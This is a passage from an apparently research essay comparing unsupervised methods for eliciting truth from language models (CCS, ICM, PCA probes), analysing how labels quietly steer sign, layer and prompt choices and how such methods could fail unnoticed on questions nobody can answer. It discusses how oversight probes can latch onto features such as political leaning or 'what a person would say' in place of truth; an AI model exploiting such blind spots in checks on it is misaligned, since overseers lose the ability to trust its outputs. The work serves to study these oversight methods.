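The given labels are correct in every row except the third, where they are single human judgments and often wrong. Starting from eight wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately, so the method seems to find the sign without relying on the given labels. It can do this because the labels are the words "True" and "False", whose meaning the model has already learned from text.

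When the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, ICM's labels were no better than guesses, since nothing in the model connects good poetry with that word. The prompting method in the 2026 tests resembles ICM but takes less compute, and it produces labels of similar accuracy. Its failures in those tests suggest that ICM could also fail when something more prominent than truth makes the labels predictable.

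Choosing between a candidate and its negation takes only one bit of information, but it can require many labels if the labels are poor. For the blog posts, five annotators guessed which of two posts a man had written and were right on 53.8 percent of 48 training pairs. If the errors are independent, a candidate that is right 80 percent of the time would agree with such labels only 52.3 percent of the time. Someone using 48 of these labels would choose it over its negation with a probability of about 62 percent, and would need around 1,300 labels to raise that to 95 percent.

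### Which labels each study used

All three lines of work present their methods as unsupervised. The table shows how the researchers made the choices that the methods leave open.

| Choice | CCS, Burns and colleagues | ICM, Wen and colleagues | CCS and PCA, Canavan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Higher accuracy on test labels | No labels | Higher AUROC on labels |
| Layer | Last layer; encoder or decoder by CCS loss | Not needed | Best CCS result on the original GSM8K, by labels |
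| Prompt | Average over about nine; in one small-data test, the best by labels | Fixed | Fixed for each task |
| Settings | Fixed learning rate | $\alpha$ lowered if the search was slow, without validation data | No tuning on labels reported |
| Run or checkpoint | Lowest CCS loss of ten runs | Three passes through the data | No labeled choice reported |

Burns and colleagues also used labels to balance the two classes in their datasets, and Canavan and colleagues used them to keep one correct and one incorrect solution for each math problem before making their changes. A user with unlabeled questions can't do either, and both normalization and the adjusted direct answers work best with balanced classes.

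The evidence for ICM is the cleanest. Wen and colleagues used labels to pick the best layer and sign for CCS, and ICM still outperformed it by 10 to 28 points. Their choice of eight starting labels for ICM is less certain, because they made it after preliminary runs and don't explain how they judged those runs.

In the 2026 tests, the sign and the layer were chosen using answers that a real user wouldn't have, which should make failures more convincing. The layer is a partial exception, because Poulis and colleagues found that the best layer varies by task, and the one that suited math may have hurt the probes on political statements. But the prompting methods, which don't depend on a layer, also followed political leaning.

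The labels might have been more useful for training. For CCS, the nearest comparison is a probe that Burns and colleagues trained on about 600 labeled examples per dataset, which reached 83.7 percent accuracy, 12.5 points more than CCS. But CCS needs only about 25 labels to find its sign, and a linear probe with thousands of weights would probably learn little from so few. On the malware task with the larger model, the probe trained on number comparisons did much better than the label-free methods, even though their signs were chosen using labels from the malware task itself.

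ICM used no labels, so there were none to train on instead. But Wen and colleagues compared it with training on human labels in another experiment, in which models learned to judge an assistant's replies. ICM with 5,000 unlabeled pairs beat training on 512 human-labeled pairs by 6 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet and by 15.2 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model. Training on 5,000 human labels was better than ICM for Sonnet and slightly worse for Haiku.

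### Did the search or the selection do the work?

Choosing the right sign gives 71.2 percent accuracy instead of 28.8. One bit from the labels could make this 42-point difference only because the search had already reduced an enormous number of directions to one line. Under the simple split of credit, the labels still get credit for the whole gain, as they did with the cat-and-dog classifier and its reverse.

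The labeled probe beat guessing by 33.7 points and CCS beat it by 21.2, so the search plus one bit recovered roughly 63 percent of the gain from about 600 labels. Asking the model directly recovered 51 percent. PCA on the same contrast pairs, which uses no consistency loss, averaged 70.1 percent accuracy and recovered 60 percent of the gain. Most of the narrowing therefore seems to come from the contrast pairs and the normalization, and comparatively little from the logic of truth that motivated CCS.

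The opposite reading is stronger where several features compete. In the experiment with articles about companies, the search produced good and bad probes in similar numbers, and the loss did not favor the good ones. If someone reported only the best probe, much of the result would come from the labels used to choose it. When the prompt mentioned the professor, accuracy fell even though labels had been used to choose the sign and the layer. A larger pool might have contained a better direction, as the PCA ensembles suggest for the political statements, but choosing that direction would then be the main problem.

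### No answer key to check against

Failures are easier to detect in domain adaptation than under this proposal. Researchers who choose an adapted model without target labels can reveal the labels afterwards, calculate the selection gap and learn whether a validator failed. For questions that nobody can answer, they cannot identify the oracle selection or measure the gap. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could fail in such a setting without anyone noticing until the consequences were serious.

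The trusted labels also differ from those in the drawings example, where the team could label a random sample of the drawings. Here the labels come from questions that people can answer, but the chosen feature will be used on questions they can't, so in domain adaptation terms these are source labels. A feature for "what a person would say" could mislead the choice, as color did in Colored MNIST, because it matches the truth wherever people know the answer.

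Researchers can partly simulate not knowing the answers by choosing a feature with labels for easy questions and then testing it on harder questions whose answers they have held back, as in the tests with number comparisons. Forecasts would come closer to the real problem, because nobody, including the people who choose the feature, can label a question about next year's events today, but researchers can check a year later which candidate was right.
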